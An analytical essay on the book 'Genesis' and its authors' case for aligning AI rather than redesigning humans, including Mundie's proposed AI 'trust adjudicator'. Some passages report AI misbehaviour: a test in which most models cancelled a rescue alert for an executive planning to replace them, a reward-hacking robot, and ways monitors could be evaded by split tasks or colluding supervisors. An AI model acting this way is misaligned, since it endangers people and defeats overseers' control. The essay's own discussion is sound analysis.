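# Human–AI coevolution and biological enhancement in "Genesis" by Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie

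## The book and the question at its centre

*Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* (2024) is a book about artificial intelligence (AI) by the American statesman Henry Kissinger and two technology executives, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt. Little, Brown published it on 19 November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death. Most of it covers AI's effects on knowledge, politics, war, the economy and science. In the last numbered chapter, the authors ask whether people should alter their own bodies and minds to keep up with more capable machines or shape the machines to be more like people. They consider brain implants and genetic redesign, find the extreme versions generally undesirable, and prefer to shape the machines.

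### The authors and the making of the book

Kissinger grew up in a Jewish family in Germany, emigrated to the United States in 1938 and served in the US Army during the Second World War. He taught at Harvard for two decades before becoming National Security Advisor and then Secretary of State under Presidents Nixon and Ford. Schmidt joined Google in 2001 and led it as chief executive and later executive chairman. According to his biography on the publisher's page (Hachette Book Group, *Genesis*), Mundie spent 22 years at Microsoft and retired in 2014 as its chief research and strategy officer. He also advised OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and CSIS's *Book Launch* (2024), the notice for a launch event in Washington, introduces him in that role. The title page also credits a fourth person as "with Eleanor Runde".

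Kissinger became interested in AI by chance, in his nineties. Mundie explained how in an interview on the Top Traders Unplugged podcast, *The AI Revolution That Will Redefine What It Means to Be Human* (2026). He and Schmidt had helped to plan an annual meeting that Kissinger attended, and the programme included a session on AI. Kissinger was struck by the prospect of machines that would exceed human capabilities, and decided to spend his remaining years helping people understand the consequences. He had trained in history and philosophy and knew little about computing, so he first spent a year or more learning. Schmidt introduced him to leading developers, among them Dario Amodei, who went on to head the AI company Anthropic. Ralph Losey, in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, a review that draws on a long interview with Schmidt, relates that Amodei once invited Kissinger to try a model.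 Kissinger asked it to design a new religion that would spread rapidly. According to Schmidt, the detailed reply made Kissinger grasp the power of the technology.

The first book to come out of this was *The Age of AI* (2021), which Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its themes included the dangers of automated military strikes and the way AI systems reflect the values of the civilisation that builds them, according to *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* in the magazine Noema. Mundie edited the manuscript at Kissinger's request and told him that it helped readers see the benefits and the risks, "but it doesn't tell them what to do about it." Mundie had been thinking about that problem through his work with OpenAI, and the two discussed it in their regular conversations until Kissinger said it was time to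 write a book together. Schmidt joined because he had things to add that the first book had left out.

Kissinger worked on the text until he died on 29 November 2023. At 100, he was also trying to start talks between the United States and China on limiting AI arms, as the Nixon Foundation's *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025) recounts. After his death, Schmidt and Mundie completed the manuscript, as they say he had asked them to do. The Washington Times (2024), which obtained an advance copy, describes this as a dying request.

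Schmidt and Mundie give slightly different accounts of how much work remained when Kissinger died. Schmidt has said that Kissinger led the writing and editing and finished the last chapter in the week before his death, while Mundie says only that "we finished it just after Henry passed away." Both can be true if Kissinger left a full draft that the others revised. Neither says who wrote which parts, so it is safest to read the "we" of the strategy chapter as all three men, and to be wary of attributing a given sentence to Kissinger.

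### How the book builds up to "Strategy"

The eight chapters fall into three parts, whose titles, like the book's, allude to the Bible. Part I, "In the Beginning", contains "Discovery", "The Brain" and "Reality". Part II, "The Four Branches", covers politics, security, prosperity and science. Part III, "The Tree of Life", has one chapter, "Strategy", which begins on page 183 and, at about thirty pages, is the longest of the eight. A short conclusion follows. Given Mundie's complaint about the first book, readers would look to Part III for an answer to "what to do about it".

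Much of the book before this point argues that humans are about to meet something more capable than themselves. One chapter opens with the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which the Aztec emperor received the newcomers, took their advice and became their hostage. Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the chapter as being about whether AI might conquer us. In the security chapter, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie expect several superior machine intelligences to emerge, and argue that only AI can manage some of the risks. In the prosperity chapter, they worry that many people could become passive consumers of what the machines produce.

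In his podcast interview, Mundie gives the plainest explanation of why the authors expect humans to fall behind. He estimates that the brain's circuits cycle about 30 times a second, while computer chips run at billions of cycles a second, tens of millions of times faster. He grants that the brain does a great deal in parallel and on very little power, so the comparison doesn't measure intelligence. He also argues that people learn mostly through their eyes and ears, which are slow and coarse channels, whereas a machine can take in the digitised record of human writing and images directly.

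The third point is about combining knowledge, and it matters most for what follows. *Genesis* calls AI systems polymaths, because a single system draws on every field it has learned whenever it answers a question. A group of human specialists cannot easily match this, since the amount of communication needed grows roughly with the square of the number of people. Five people form 10 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and fifty people form 1,225. Mundie concludes that machines will routinely have insights that humans cannot reach, and that people may not understand some of them even after an explanation. He adds that humans will never take in as much as the machines do, "at least as we exist as a species today", a qualification that leads into the strategy chapter.

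### More like them, or more like us

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie think one question must define human strategy: "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" (pp. 184–185, as quoted by Losey).

The gap between humans and AI can be narrowed from either side, so the question yields two routes. On the first, humans change. *Genesis* discusses deliberate alterations to the human body or genome that would raise human abilities, here called self-redesign. Two examples are brain–computer interfaces and heritable genetic change. A brain–computer interface is a device that reads the brain's electrical signals, and sometimes sends signals back, so that a person and a computer can exchange information without a keyboard, a screen or speech. Heritable genetic change means altering the DNA of an embryo, an egg or a sperm cell in a way that passes to later generations. An implant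 affects the person who receives it, and a surgeon may be able to remove it, whereas a heritable change reaches descendants who had no say in it. *Genesis* imagines a society that uses such changes to create a hereditary line of people designed to work better with AI.

The second route is to change the machines. This work is usually called alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit human values and intentions. Mundie recalls that discussion in OpenAI's early years always came back to safety and alignment, and that alignment proved harder because it raised the question of whose values to use. Alignment becomes more urgent as developers approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025), which introduces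 an interview with Mundie, similarly defines AGI as a synthetic intelligence with all the capabilities of a human mind or more.

The word "like" means different things in the two halves of the question. Humans would become more like machines by acquiring their abilities, such as speed, memory and breadth of knowledge, while machines would become more like humans mainly by being given human values. Those values would make the gap in ability safer to live with but would not close it, because a machine with impeccable human values could still outthink every person alive. Asked what the choice meant to him, Mundie drew the distinction more loosely, describing one side as getting AI to conform, or constraining it to be only a little better than we are, and the other as using it to make humans more capable. Limiting a machine's abilities and instilling values in it are different policies, and a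 developer could pursue either without the other.

The routes also do not exclude each other. Mundie sees three possible long-run outcomes. One kind of intellect may exceed the other by so much that the relationship becomes irrelevant or worse, which is the existential threat people commonly discuss. The two may settle into a lasting symbiosis, which he compares to that of the pilot fish and the whale. Or they may merge into some hybrid, with humans changing by design while the machines improve themselves.

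Two further terms describe how the relationship might develop. Coexistence means that humans and AI live side by side without anyone redesigning the humans. In biology, coevolution means that two species each adapt to the other over many generations, as flowers and the insects that pollinate them have done. In *Genesis* it means that humans and AI change in response to each other, and the change may extend to human biology; the section on redesign is titled "Coevolution: Artificial Humans". The comparison is loose, because flowers and insects adapted through natural selection, which nobody planned. Mundie thinks that people are now changing their surroundings too fast for natural selection to keep up, so any human adaptation would have to be deliberate.

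He also treats the terms as successive stages. In his account, every earlier invention was a tool, and in 2026 he still placed humanity mostly in a tool phase, with coexistence beginning to emerge as AI systems act more independently. In an earlier interview with Lynn Thoman, in *AI Will Transform the World*, he called AI a new, non-biological species that we are coexisting with now, on the way to a long period of coevolution. *Genesis* recommends the same order. On page 205 it encourages coexistence and warns against reckless attempts at "premature coevolution", which is an objection to the timing and leaves open whether coevolution should eventually happen.

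### Ferguson's foreword and "Homo technicus"

The historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, wrote the foreword in July 2024, and it appears in full in the 2025 Czech edition of *Genesis*. He attributes the book's optimism to Mundie and Schmidt, and the warnings that run through it to Kissinger, the oldest of the three. In his summary, Mundie and Schmidt look forward to the evolution of "Homo technicus", a human being able to live in symbiosis with machine technology. They think AI could set a new standard of wealth and well-being, lighten or even abolish the burden of labour and class, and bring living standards closer together regardless of race, sex, nationality or family. The warnings he attributes to Kissinger include the claims that human survival is at stake and that a race to build the first superintelligence would create a security dilemma of existential importance.

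"Homo technicus" is the name of a new kind of human living in symbiosis with machines. The name suggests an answer to the question on pages 184–185, but the description is vaguer. A person could live in symbiosis with machines by relying on them all day with an unaltered body, by carrying an implant, or by inheriting an edited genome, and only the last two involve self-redesign. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie use the phrase to express a hope about the relationship, without committing to a method.

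Ferguson divides the credit based on his knowledge of Kissinger's earlier work. He traces the warnings to *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), in which Kissinger examined how another new technology would affect relations between great powers, and to a 2018 essay on AI in *The Atlantic*. These works are better evidence of what Kissinger feared than of who drafted which parts of *Genesis*. Later interviews support Ferguson's division better for Mundie than for Schmidt. Mundie has said that he expects something to come after *Homo sapiens*, by our own design. Schmidt, speaking to American public radio in February 2025, dwelt on AI systems as "the great addiction machines and the great persuaders" and on the possibility that people would either worship the new intelligence or go to war against it.

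Ferguson sides with the warnings. He accepts that AI already brings benefits, especially in medicine, but answers that medical progress in the twentieth century did not prevent two world wars and the Holocaust. His main example is nuclear fission. Eighty years after its discovery, the world has about 12,500 nuclear warheads and 436 power reactors. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he made a related comparison and called for arms control between the United States and China.

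Ferguson hears Kissinger most clearly in a passage near the end of the book about how people will divide over AI. In it, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie predict that some people will find stability in what others find restrictive, and that some will praise as necessary steps towards fulfilling human potential what others see as a wilful plunge into disaster. They expect the fearful to slow their own development and sabotage that of others, and the confident to hide what they can do and speed up in secret.

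## The case for redesigning humans, and the authors' case against it

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie discuss self-redesign in the section "Coevolution: Artificial Humans". They begin from the prospect that people will "no longer be the only or even the principal actors on our planet", in a passage that The Washington Times quotes. They also note that engineers are already working on a closer fusion of humans and machines. The argument for joining in has five steps:

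1. Machines already exceed people in some abilities, and the gap will grow.
2. When one party is far more capable than another, the weaker may lose its agency, meaning its power to make its own decisions and act on them.
3. People could narrow the gap by raising their own abilities.
4. Two ways to do this are brain–computer interfaces and a hereditary line of people designed to work well with AI.
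5. People who want to keep their agency therefore have a reason to redesign themselves.

The authors accept that machines will outpace us, but they object to the remedies in step 4. The US military was already treating one of them, brain–computer interfaces, as a priority in 2023, with possible uses such as controlling a battleship. Another, the hereditary line, is a thought experiment about what some society might choose to do.

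Some people in the industry accept the whole argument, at least for brain technology. Vie McCoy, a researcher who announced their resignation from OpenAI in December 2026, expects people to end up like animals in a zoo run by AI. The Intellectualist (2026), in *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines*, explains that humanity could survive and even prosper in such a future while losing the ability to govern itself. Huffman (2026), in *Coevolution*, quotes McCoy's proposal that developers slow the most advanced models and that people use neurotechnology to make themselves smarter before they decide whether to let AI systems improve themselves. McCoy calls this plan "Coevolution". *Genesis* uses the same word but puts a period of coexistence before any redesign.

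### What the speed comparison shows

Step 1 rests partly on Mundie's comparison between the speeds of brains and computer chips. For a brain at 30 cycles a second and a chip at one billion, the ratio is

1,000,000,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 33,000,000.

A chip running at three billion cycles per second goes through 100 million times as many cycles as a brain does in the same time. The slower of the two chips goes through as many cycles in one second as a brain does in about 33 million seconds, or a little over a year.

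Clock rates alone can't settle the comparison, however, because the work a processor does in a second also depends on how much it does in each cycle, and Mundie himself grants that the brain does a great deal at once. If a brain performed 33 million operations per cycle and the one-billion-cycle chip performed only one, the two would do the same number of operations per second. Real AI chips also do many things at once, so this example doesn't prove that brains keep up. Desktop computers already ran at about three billion cycles a second in the early 2000s, when none of them could hold a conversation. The chips behind today's AI models have similar clock rates, but they do far more in each cycle, and the models use better methods and more data.

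The two kinds of cycle also may not be comparable. Edward Lee, who teaches electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, thinks human cognition probably does not resemble computation, a view he discusses with Mason in *Coevolution of Humans and Machines w/ Edward A. Lee*. If he is right, we can learn little about what a brain can do by counting its cycles.

The comparison is more useful for choosing between the two means of enhancement, because only a brain–computer interface helps if speed is the problem. If a genetic change doubled the brain's rate to 60 cycles a second, the one-billion-cycle chip would still be about 17 million times faster. A tenfold increase would leave it more than three million times faster. Genetic enhancement therefore does almost nothing to close the gap in speed. An interface doesn't speed up the brain either, but it connects the brain to fast hardware,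 so the person and the machine can do some things quickly together.

Genetic change might still improve other abilities. Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them* cites the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain seemed to the physicist Hans Bethe to belong to another species. Von Neumann's nerve cells presumably fired at about the same rate as anyone else's. Gene editing might produce more people who reason as well as he did, but they would be no closer to the speed of a chip.

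The link is also limited by the speed of the brain at one end. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines using a headband that turns brain signals into text. The wearer looks at a plot for ten seconds, the device infers what the wearer wants changed, and an AI agent hands the job to a subagent. In those ten seconds, the brain completes about 300 cycles, while the chip running at one billion cycles per second completes ten billion. The headband saves the wearer some typing, but the agents carry out the task.

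The Conversation's *Merging our brains with machines won't stop the rise of the robots* raised a similar doubt after Elon Musk suggested that people might avoid irrelevance by merging with machines. The article questioned both the hardware and the role the brain would play. As the machine half improves, the human does a smaller share of the thinking, which weakens the case for merging as a way to keep humans in charge.

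### Does the weaker party lose control?

Genesis illustrates step 2 with the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which, as Michigan Public summarises it, the Aztecs seem to have mistaken the newcomers for gods. The story shows how a ruler can lose control gradually, starting with advice that seems worth taking. It is weaker evidence that a gap in ability is enough to cause the loss. The Spaniards wanted gold and land, they had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. A more capable party that didn't want to take anything might have left the Aztecs alone, which is why the authors put so much hope in alignment.

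People might also give up control willingly. Schmidt imagines an AI system that follows reasoning better than humans do and rules under a constitution, like the philosopher-king of ancient political thought. He thinks people would revolt even against a perfect ruler, since human societies tolerate some deviance and mistakes, and he prefers democracy. His prediction suggests that people would want their agency back. They might not be able to recover it from a far more capable ruler, and someone worried about that has a reason to act before the gap in ability grows too wide.

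### The objections to enhancement

The authors fear that redesign could cause "the human race to split into multiple lines, some infinitely more powerful than others". This concern applies mainly to heritable changes. Unequal access to implants could divide rich from poor, but the children of people with implants would be born without them. Even heritable changes would not keep two groups apart if their members had children together. A child gets half of its genes from each parent, so a package of many edits would break up and mix within a few generations. A lasting split would require enhanced people to have children mostly with each other, or to edit each new generation. Both are possible, especially in a society that had set out to create a hereditary line.

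Some enthusiasts also expect a split. Metatrends' *Humanity Is About to "Fork"* predicts that life-extending treatments, including gene editing, will divide humanity into people who embrace them and people who refuse them on principle. People are less free to refuse an enhancement that helps them compete, because they may lose work or influence to those who accept it. Parents could feel obliged to enhance their children for the same reason.

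A country that abstained alone would not prevent the split either, because any other society could still create an enhanced line. Mundie makes a similar argument about AGI in his Marketplace interview, calling a shutdown a lost cause unless every actor on the planet complies. Preventing a split would likewise take an international agreement on heritable enhancement and enough monitoring for countries to trust it.

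The authors also warn that if AI supplies the extra mental capacity, people could come to depend biologically and psychologically on a "foreign" intelligence. Psychological dependence can develop without surgery. In an essay for Time published the same month as the book, Schmidt and Mundie describe smartphones and social media algorithms as "intellectual prostheses" that have already shaped people's thoughts and values. An implant could deepen the dependence because removing it might harm the user, and the user might be unable to tell which thoughts the machine had supplied.

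This is the most serious of the book's objections because it undermines the reason for enhancement, which was to let people keep making their own decisions. If an AI system supplies part of an enhanced person's judgement, that person is no longer an independent check on AI, and whoever controls the system has some control over the person. Commenting on McCoy's plan, the software engineer Huffman says he would like a mathematics coprocessor connected to his brain but would refuse an internet connection. The distinction is useful because he could check the coprocessor's sums and still think without it. But the gap that worries the authors is mostly in breadth of knowledge and insight, and a device that only did arithmetic would barely narrow it.

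Reliance on AI is less of a problem for genetic change. AI might help design the edits, and parents might have to trust a design that nobody fully understood, but the child's brain would work without any outside system. Reliance alone is also not enough reason to choose between changing humans and changing machines, since Schmidt and Mundie expect to need AI to keep other AI under control.

On page 190 the authors add that biological upgrading "might backfire to become a greater limitation on ourselves", as Losey quotes them. Many genes affect more than one trait, for example, so an edit that improved memory might damage something else. A person designed to work with one generation of AI might also be poorly suited to the next, and could not exchange their inherited genome for a newer one. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had earlier given a similar warning that trying to get rid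 of negative emotions could have unforeseen side effects, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How to Become the Engineers of Our Own Evolution*.

The danger that enhancement could backfire is a good reason to run long trials and to start with changes that doctors can undo. It is a weaker reason to rule out enhancement permanently, because the risk should fall as biologists learn more. How much risk is acceptable also depends on the alternative. A dying patient may reasonably accept a dangerous treatment that a healthy person should refuse. Similarly, a risky upgrade might be worth trying if humanity were about to lose control of its future, but it would be much harder to justify if alignment worked well.

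This objection is in some tension with the fear of a split, because humanity would divide into unequal lines only if the upgrades worked. Nobody knows in advance whether they will work or fail, so both possibilities count against enhancement, but it would be a mistake to add them up as though both were likely to happen together.

### The verdict in "Genesis"

Losey reports the authors' conclusion that extreme self-redesign may not be necessary and is anyway "generally undesirable". This leaves open the possibility that such redesign could prove necessary, and "generally" allows for exceptions. The conclusion also doesn't rule out modest changes, such as an implant that restores lost hearing. The Washington Times coverage could give readers the wrong impression, because it begins with a warning that people "might need to consider biologically engineering themselves" and mentions only later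 that the authors find such redesign undesirable.

The authors add that if people are "unwilling or unable" to become more like the machines, they must make the machines more like people while they still can. Unlike people who are unable to redesign themselves, those who are unwilling have a choice, and they may change their minds if the machines prove hard to align.

On page 205, the authors warn against "premature coevolution". If they mean the same extreme redesign they reject on page 190, the two statements fit badly together, because waiting does not make an undesirable change desirable. The statements are easier to reconcile if coevolution includes milder changes, in which case the authors reject extreme redesign in general and want to postpone the rest. They also indicate that people should define dignity first. Without a definition, they write, we would not know whether an AI "could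 be entirely unified with a human".

### What Schmidt and Mundie have said since

Schmidt and Mundie leave the question more open in their Time essay. They ask whether people might take charge of their own evolution through "self-engineering to maintain human agency", and describe themselves as cautious. They write that altering human biology carries ethical and evolutionary risks, but that leaving exploration to AI might lead people to forsake what makes them human. They also write that human psychology and physiology "will need to co-evolve with AI", and mention the possibility of curing all diseases and of digital immortality.

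The worry about exploration would remain a reason for enhancement even if AI were aligned. A machine with excellent values could still make all the discoveries, and people might have little left to do except study its results. Even so, the essay does not recommend redesigning humans, and it repeats the book's conditional sentence almost word for word. Kissinger did not sign the essay, which may explain the difference in tone. Its two authors were also introducing the book to magazine readers, and may have preferred to raise the question and leave the answer to the book.

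Mundie went further in his March 2026 interview with Top Traders Unplugged, saying that our relationship with AI passes through three phases: tool, coexistence, and a third that he did not name there. His earlier interview with Thoman suggests the third is coevolution. He sees coexistence as the time for humans to decide what they want to become, with AI as a collaborator that can help them understand their own biology and perhaps their own thinking.

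Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Mundie's former company, Microsoft, shares Mundie's view that AI could become a new species but sees this as a danger. The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival ‘silicon species’* (2026) reports his view that a system able to set its own goals, earn its own money and own assets would amount to a new species, and might not act in humanity's interests. Developers could choose not to build such systems. Mundie's second phase might then never fully arrive, and there would be less reason to redesign people to match it.

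Mundie also said that "human evolution as it has been for all the time is over". Taken literally, this is wrong. According to National Geographic, conventional evolution is "alive and well in our species", and researchers have identified dozens of fairly recent examples. One is a mutation that helps Aboriginal Australians, whose ancestors reached the continent about 50,000 years ago, cope with extreme heat. But 50,000 years is roughly 2,000 human generations, so Mundie is right that natural selection is too slow to keep up with changes that take years or decades. That doesn't mean people must edit their genes, since they have usually adapted to rapid change through new laws, schools and tools.

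The biologist E. O. Wilson made a similar claim long before current AI systems existed. Philosophy Now's *When Paths Diverge* quotes him as saying that humanity was about to "decommission natural selection" and would soon have to decide what it wished to become. Mundie adds that AI could supply the knowledge needed to carry out that decision. He expects the change to grow out of medicine. Doctors can already correct some genetic defects and partly replace lost hearing or sight, and he asks what such methods could become after a century's worth of progress, which he thinks may now take ten years.

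Near the end of the interview he considered whether people should merge with AI. He was not content with a symbiosis like the one between humans and their pets, and asked, "is that all we want?" He said people might see good things in both humans and machines and decide that "maybe they should just be one," but he did not recommend it. He then recalled that Kissinger, near the end of his life, kept asking him where the philosophers were.

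In September 2026, researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, discussed a related idea at a meeting that Google partly funded. The idea was symbiogenesis, the process by which separate organisms combine into a new form of life. The institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* gives the example of simple cells that absorbed others and became complex ones. James Evans, one of the organisers, said that this way of thinking allows for an AI that "in some sense becomes part of us". Such a merger could preserve humanity but end its independence, as happened to the bacteria that became mitochondria, the structures that supply our cells with energy. They have lasted for more than a billion years but can no longer live on their own.

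Mundie did make one recommendation about changing humans. He said people have a limited time to secure a symbiotic relationship with the machines, and should use that time to make as many positive changes in *Homo sapiens* as they can. This is compatible with the book's warning against premature coevolution only if the premature period is fairly short. If medicine does make a century of progress in ten years, changes that were premature in 2024 could be practical by the mid-2030s, and people would need to decide by then which of them are too extreme.

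## The preferred route of making machines more like humans

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie consider extreme human self-redesign generally undesirable and prefer to make machines more like humans. Their plan, which Losey quotes from page 190, is for people to learn more about both AI and human nature and try to encode that understanding in the machines. But in a passage that The Washington Times quotes, they warn against training an AI system to understand people and then "sitting back and hoping that it respects us". They therefore want other AI systems to supervise it and a definition of dignity to specify what it must protect.

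### Written rules and unwritten norms

Developers can teach a machine how to behave by giving it rules or by rewarding it when people approve of what it does. *Strategy (Ch.8)* (2026), a blog's summary of the chapter, points out that rigid rules fail in complex situations and that a clever system can earn rewards without doing what people wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera detects no dirt might learn to cover the camera.

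Written rules also leave out much of what people know about how to behave. No law forbids telling jokes at a stranger's funeral, but almost everyone knows not to. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used the word *doxa* for the assumptions that members of a society share so fully that they rarely state them. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie hope that AI can absorb doxa by observing people, much as language models absorbed grammar. Mundie's favourite precedent is translation. The columnist Thomas Friedman relates in *The one danger that should unite the US and China* that developers trained early models on text in several languages and then discovered that the models could translate, although nobody had programmed them to.

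Given this precedent, AI can probably learn what the norms are, but it may not follow them, just as a con artist may understand honesty very well without being honest. Friedman describes a test in which researchers working with Anthropic told AI models that an executive was about to replace them, and then that the executive lay unconscious in a dangerously hot server room. More than half of the models cancelled the rescue alert, although their instructions allowed them to cancel only false alarms. The scenario was artificial, but those models had presumably learned from their training text that people condemn killing.

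Mundie and some colleagues have tried to teach morals more directly by training a language model on 200 fables from two countries, much as parents might read fables to a young child. Mundie called the experiment small but promising. Even if the model can now find the moral of a story, it might still cheat when given a task and an incentive to cheat.

According to Lang's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Oxford professor Christopher Summerfield asked Mundie at a university event in January 2025 how a machine could follow human values without the senses and instincts through which people grasp them. Mundie suggested anchoring the machine's constraints in doxa. This addresses what developers should teach, but not how a machine without human instincts would understand it. The Time essay goes a little further, because Schmidt and Mundie want the supervising AI to perceive the physical world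 as well as read about it. A camera could show a machine that people cry at funerals, though it would not make the machine feel grief. The machine may not need to feel it, since travellers often respect customs whose emotional meaning they do not share.

### Whose rules?

*Genesis* argues that no culture should dictate morality to another, and that machines should learn different moral rules for each country, and ideally for each user, within some common limits. *Strategy (Ch.8)* describes these rules as a pyramid, from international agreements and national laws down to local customs and everyday behaviour.

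Mundie has since proposed a way to collect the rules. MacFie's *Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance* quotes a talk in which Mundie imagines a "giant curated wiki" where each country's representatives fill in their own page without having to negotiate with anyone. An AI system operating in a country's "virtual sovereign environment" would apply that country's rules.

In an invented example of how this might work, a man in Country A has tested positive for a gene that causes a serious heart condition. His sister in Country B asks his clinic's AI system for the result, because she may carry the gene too. Country A forbids clinics to reveal a result without the patient's consent, and the brother has refused. Country B requires clinics to warn close relatives of a serious inherited risk.

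The system would refuse to answer if both siblings lived in Country A and would tell her if both lived in Country B. But the question comes from one country and the medical record is in the other, so the system has to determine which page of the wiki to use. The other layers may not help. There might be no treaty on the subject, and custom in both countries might call for people to keep medical secrets and also to warn their families of danger. The siblings' own wishes conflict.

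Someone has to decide which country's rules take priority. Lawyers call this problem conflict of laws, and courts' ways of dealing with it also differ between countries. The system could refuse whenever either country's rules forbid an answer. That would protect the brother's privacy, but it could also let a government that bans criticism of its leader suppress that criticism abroad. If the more permissive country's rules always took priority, people could evade a ban by asking from somewhere else. The countries could agree on a compromise, but then they would have to negotiate after all.

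Mundie told Thoman that reconciling the rules of different societies is the kind of complex problem at which AI excels and humans do not. A good system might find a compromise, such as telling the sister that anyone with her family history should take the test and offering to book one. That would give her most of what she needed and keep her brother's secret. But if Country B's law requires the clinic to disclose the actual result, this compromise would break it, and no system could obey both laws, however intelligent it was.

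Mundie's account of doxa does not settle such cases either. For Bourdieu, doxa belongs to a particular society, but in Friedman's column, the system checks a country's laws first and, where there are none, turns to doxa in the sense of universal principles such as honesty, fairness and respect for life. A summary in *An Interview with Craig Mundie* (2025) separates these ideas more clearly into positive law, which states have enacted; natural law, which is supposed to bind everyone whether or not a state enacts it; and doxa, meaning cultural norms. The universal principles are broad, which makes them easy to accept but poor at settling disputes, since both siblings could appeal to fairness.

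A country's rules can also differ from its people's values. If a government chooses who writes its page, citizens who oppose censorship may find that their AI systems enforce it. Separate rules for each user would help them only as far as the government allowed. The common limits could protect them, but countries would first have to agree on those limits.

### Dignity as a limit

"Genesis" bases its definition of dignity on the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people have inherent worth because they can reason morally and make conscious choices. He concluded that we must never treat people merely as a means to an end. Losey connects Kissinger's interest in Kant to April 1945, when Kissinger, aged 21, helped liberate the Ahlem concentration camp and saw prisoners who, he wrote, "barely looked human."

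Dignity would rule out some things that a concern for welfare alone might allow. Suppose an AI system helped people live longer by secretly manipulating them into eating better. It would have bypassed their ability to choose. *Genesis* concludes that humans should keep and exercise the power of conscious choice (p. 207), which such a system would undermine. Dignity is less useful when two people's choices conflict, as when the brother wants to decide who knows his test result and the sister wants to make an informed decision about her own health.

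The definition also matters for AI itself, because "Genesis" allows that a system that isn't human might belong to a "separate, similarly dignified category" and deserve its own standard of treatment. This creates a problem for the book's preferred route, since machines may have a stronger claim to dignity as developers get better at giving them a moral understanding like ours. It could then be harder to justify retraining them or having other systems block their actions. A definition based on moral choice would also have to explain why newborn babies have dignity, as nearly everyone believes they do.

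### AI supervising AI

Schmidt and Mundie expect AI agents to coordinate in ways that people cannot understand, so they think people will almost certainly have to rely on AI to control AI. Mundie reached this view through his work with OpenAI. He told Marketplace that he and a couple of others there could see no way to govern AI for the long term without using AI. He then spent about four years working on a broader design, and some of the people involved have built prototypes.

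Friedman reports that Mundie calls the supervisor a "trust adjudicator" and wants one in every AI-enabled system that participating countries build. In the talk that MacFie quotes, Mundie describes it as a wrapper around an existing AI. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The wrapper sees the request and the output that the AI proposes.
2. It checks them against the rules that apply.
3. If it permits the output, it signs it.
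4. Other systems would presumably ignore anything without a signature.

With a wrapper, developers would not have to rebuild the underlying AI. The wrapper might not need to be as capable as the system it supervises, because checking work can be easier than doing it. But some plans look harmless when each step is checked separately. An AI system could gather the ingredients for a poison by ordering each one from a different supplier and giving a plausible reason for each order. The wrapper would have to keep track of earlier orders to catch this. If several AI systems shared the work, their wrappers would also have to exchange information, which could mean monitoring a great deal of ordinary activity.

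The supervising AI could also be wrong, or badly aligned itself. Mundie replied to Thoman that developers can build special versions of AI that concentrate on protecting human civilisation, and that people still control the algorithms and the training material, "at least for the time being". *Genesis* suggests another possible safeguard: the several superior intelligences it expects could act as checks on each other.

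How much safety this adds depends on whether the systems make different mistakes. Suppose each of three supervisors misses one harmful action in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same action only one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If they are copies of one system, all three will miss the same one in 100, and the extra two add nothing. Real systems would probably fall in between, because different companies train their models on much of the same text. Supervisors that could communicate might also learn to cooperate against the people who installed them.

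Philipp Koralus, who hosted the Oxford event, objected to relying on one wise AI. He argued that collective intelligence comes from many independent people interacting, and preferred to give citizens their own AI advisers. Mundie replied that his design would accommodate many competing developers, so any philosopher-king would probably have rivals. He also accepted a place for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, but said they would need to be policed through technical controls. That may be difficult, because someone who can modify a model may also be able to remove its controls.

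Progress on the broader problem has been slow. In *Trusted AI*, a July 2026 article for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Pentland reported that engineers were working on practical ways to make AI agents trustworthy in trade and finance. Those fields have centuries of shared international practice to draw on. He called aligning AI with human values across cultures the bigger and harder job, and said regulation there was moving more slowly.

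### How the authors rank the options

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie would rather have no AGI than even one AGI system that is not aligned with humans. Given their hopes for what AI could bring, they presumably prefer aligned AGI to none. Their other proposals are mostly ways to get aligned AGI or prevent unaligned AGI.

| Option | What would happen | Place in the authors' thinking |
|---|---|---|
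| Aligned AGI | Machines with human values work alongside people | First choice |
| No AGI | Every developer stops before reaching it | Better than unaligned AGI, but hard to guarantee |
| Supranational licensing body | An international organisation licenses AI facilities and regulates their operation | A way to control development |
| US–China agreement | The two leading powers manage the dangers together | A way to control development |
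| AI managing security | AI systems help to keep the peace between states | Necessary for some risks |
| Extreme self-redesign | People raise their own abilities | Generally undesirable |

Even an incomplete halt might buy time for alignment research. Mundie dismisses such a halt, but he wants something similar. He told Marketplace that governments should use their economic and other powers to "at least try to slow down" uncontrolled development.

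The chapter on security in "Genesis" proposes that AI manage it. Losey quotes the authors' belief that powerful AI systems could be better than humans at keeping a balance between states. "Genesis" compares such a system to a mediator in a bitter divorce, whom both sides accept because each knows the other is self-interested. But a divorce mediator belongs to neither spouse, whereas an AI mediator would come from a company in a particular country, and the other side would need a reason to believe it was impartial.

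### How to make states comply

The Spectator's *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI* (2025), a review of *Genesis*, raises doubts about the licensing body and the US–China agreement. The reviewer asks how an international body would enforce its rules and punish violators, and whether members could share in AI's benefits while using it to suppress dissent. Even if the United States and China overcame their rivalry, other states might not accept a subordinate position forever.

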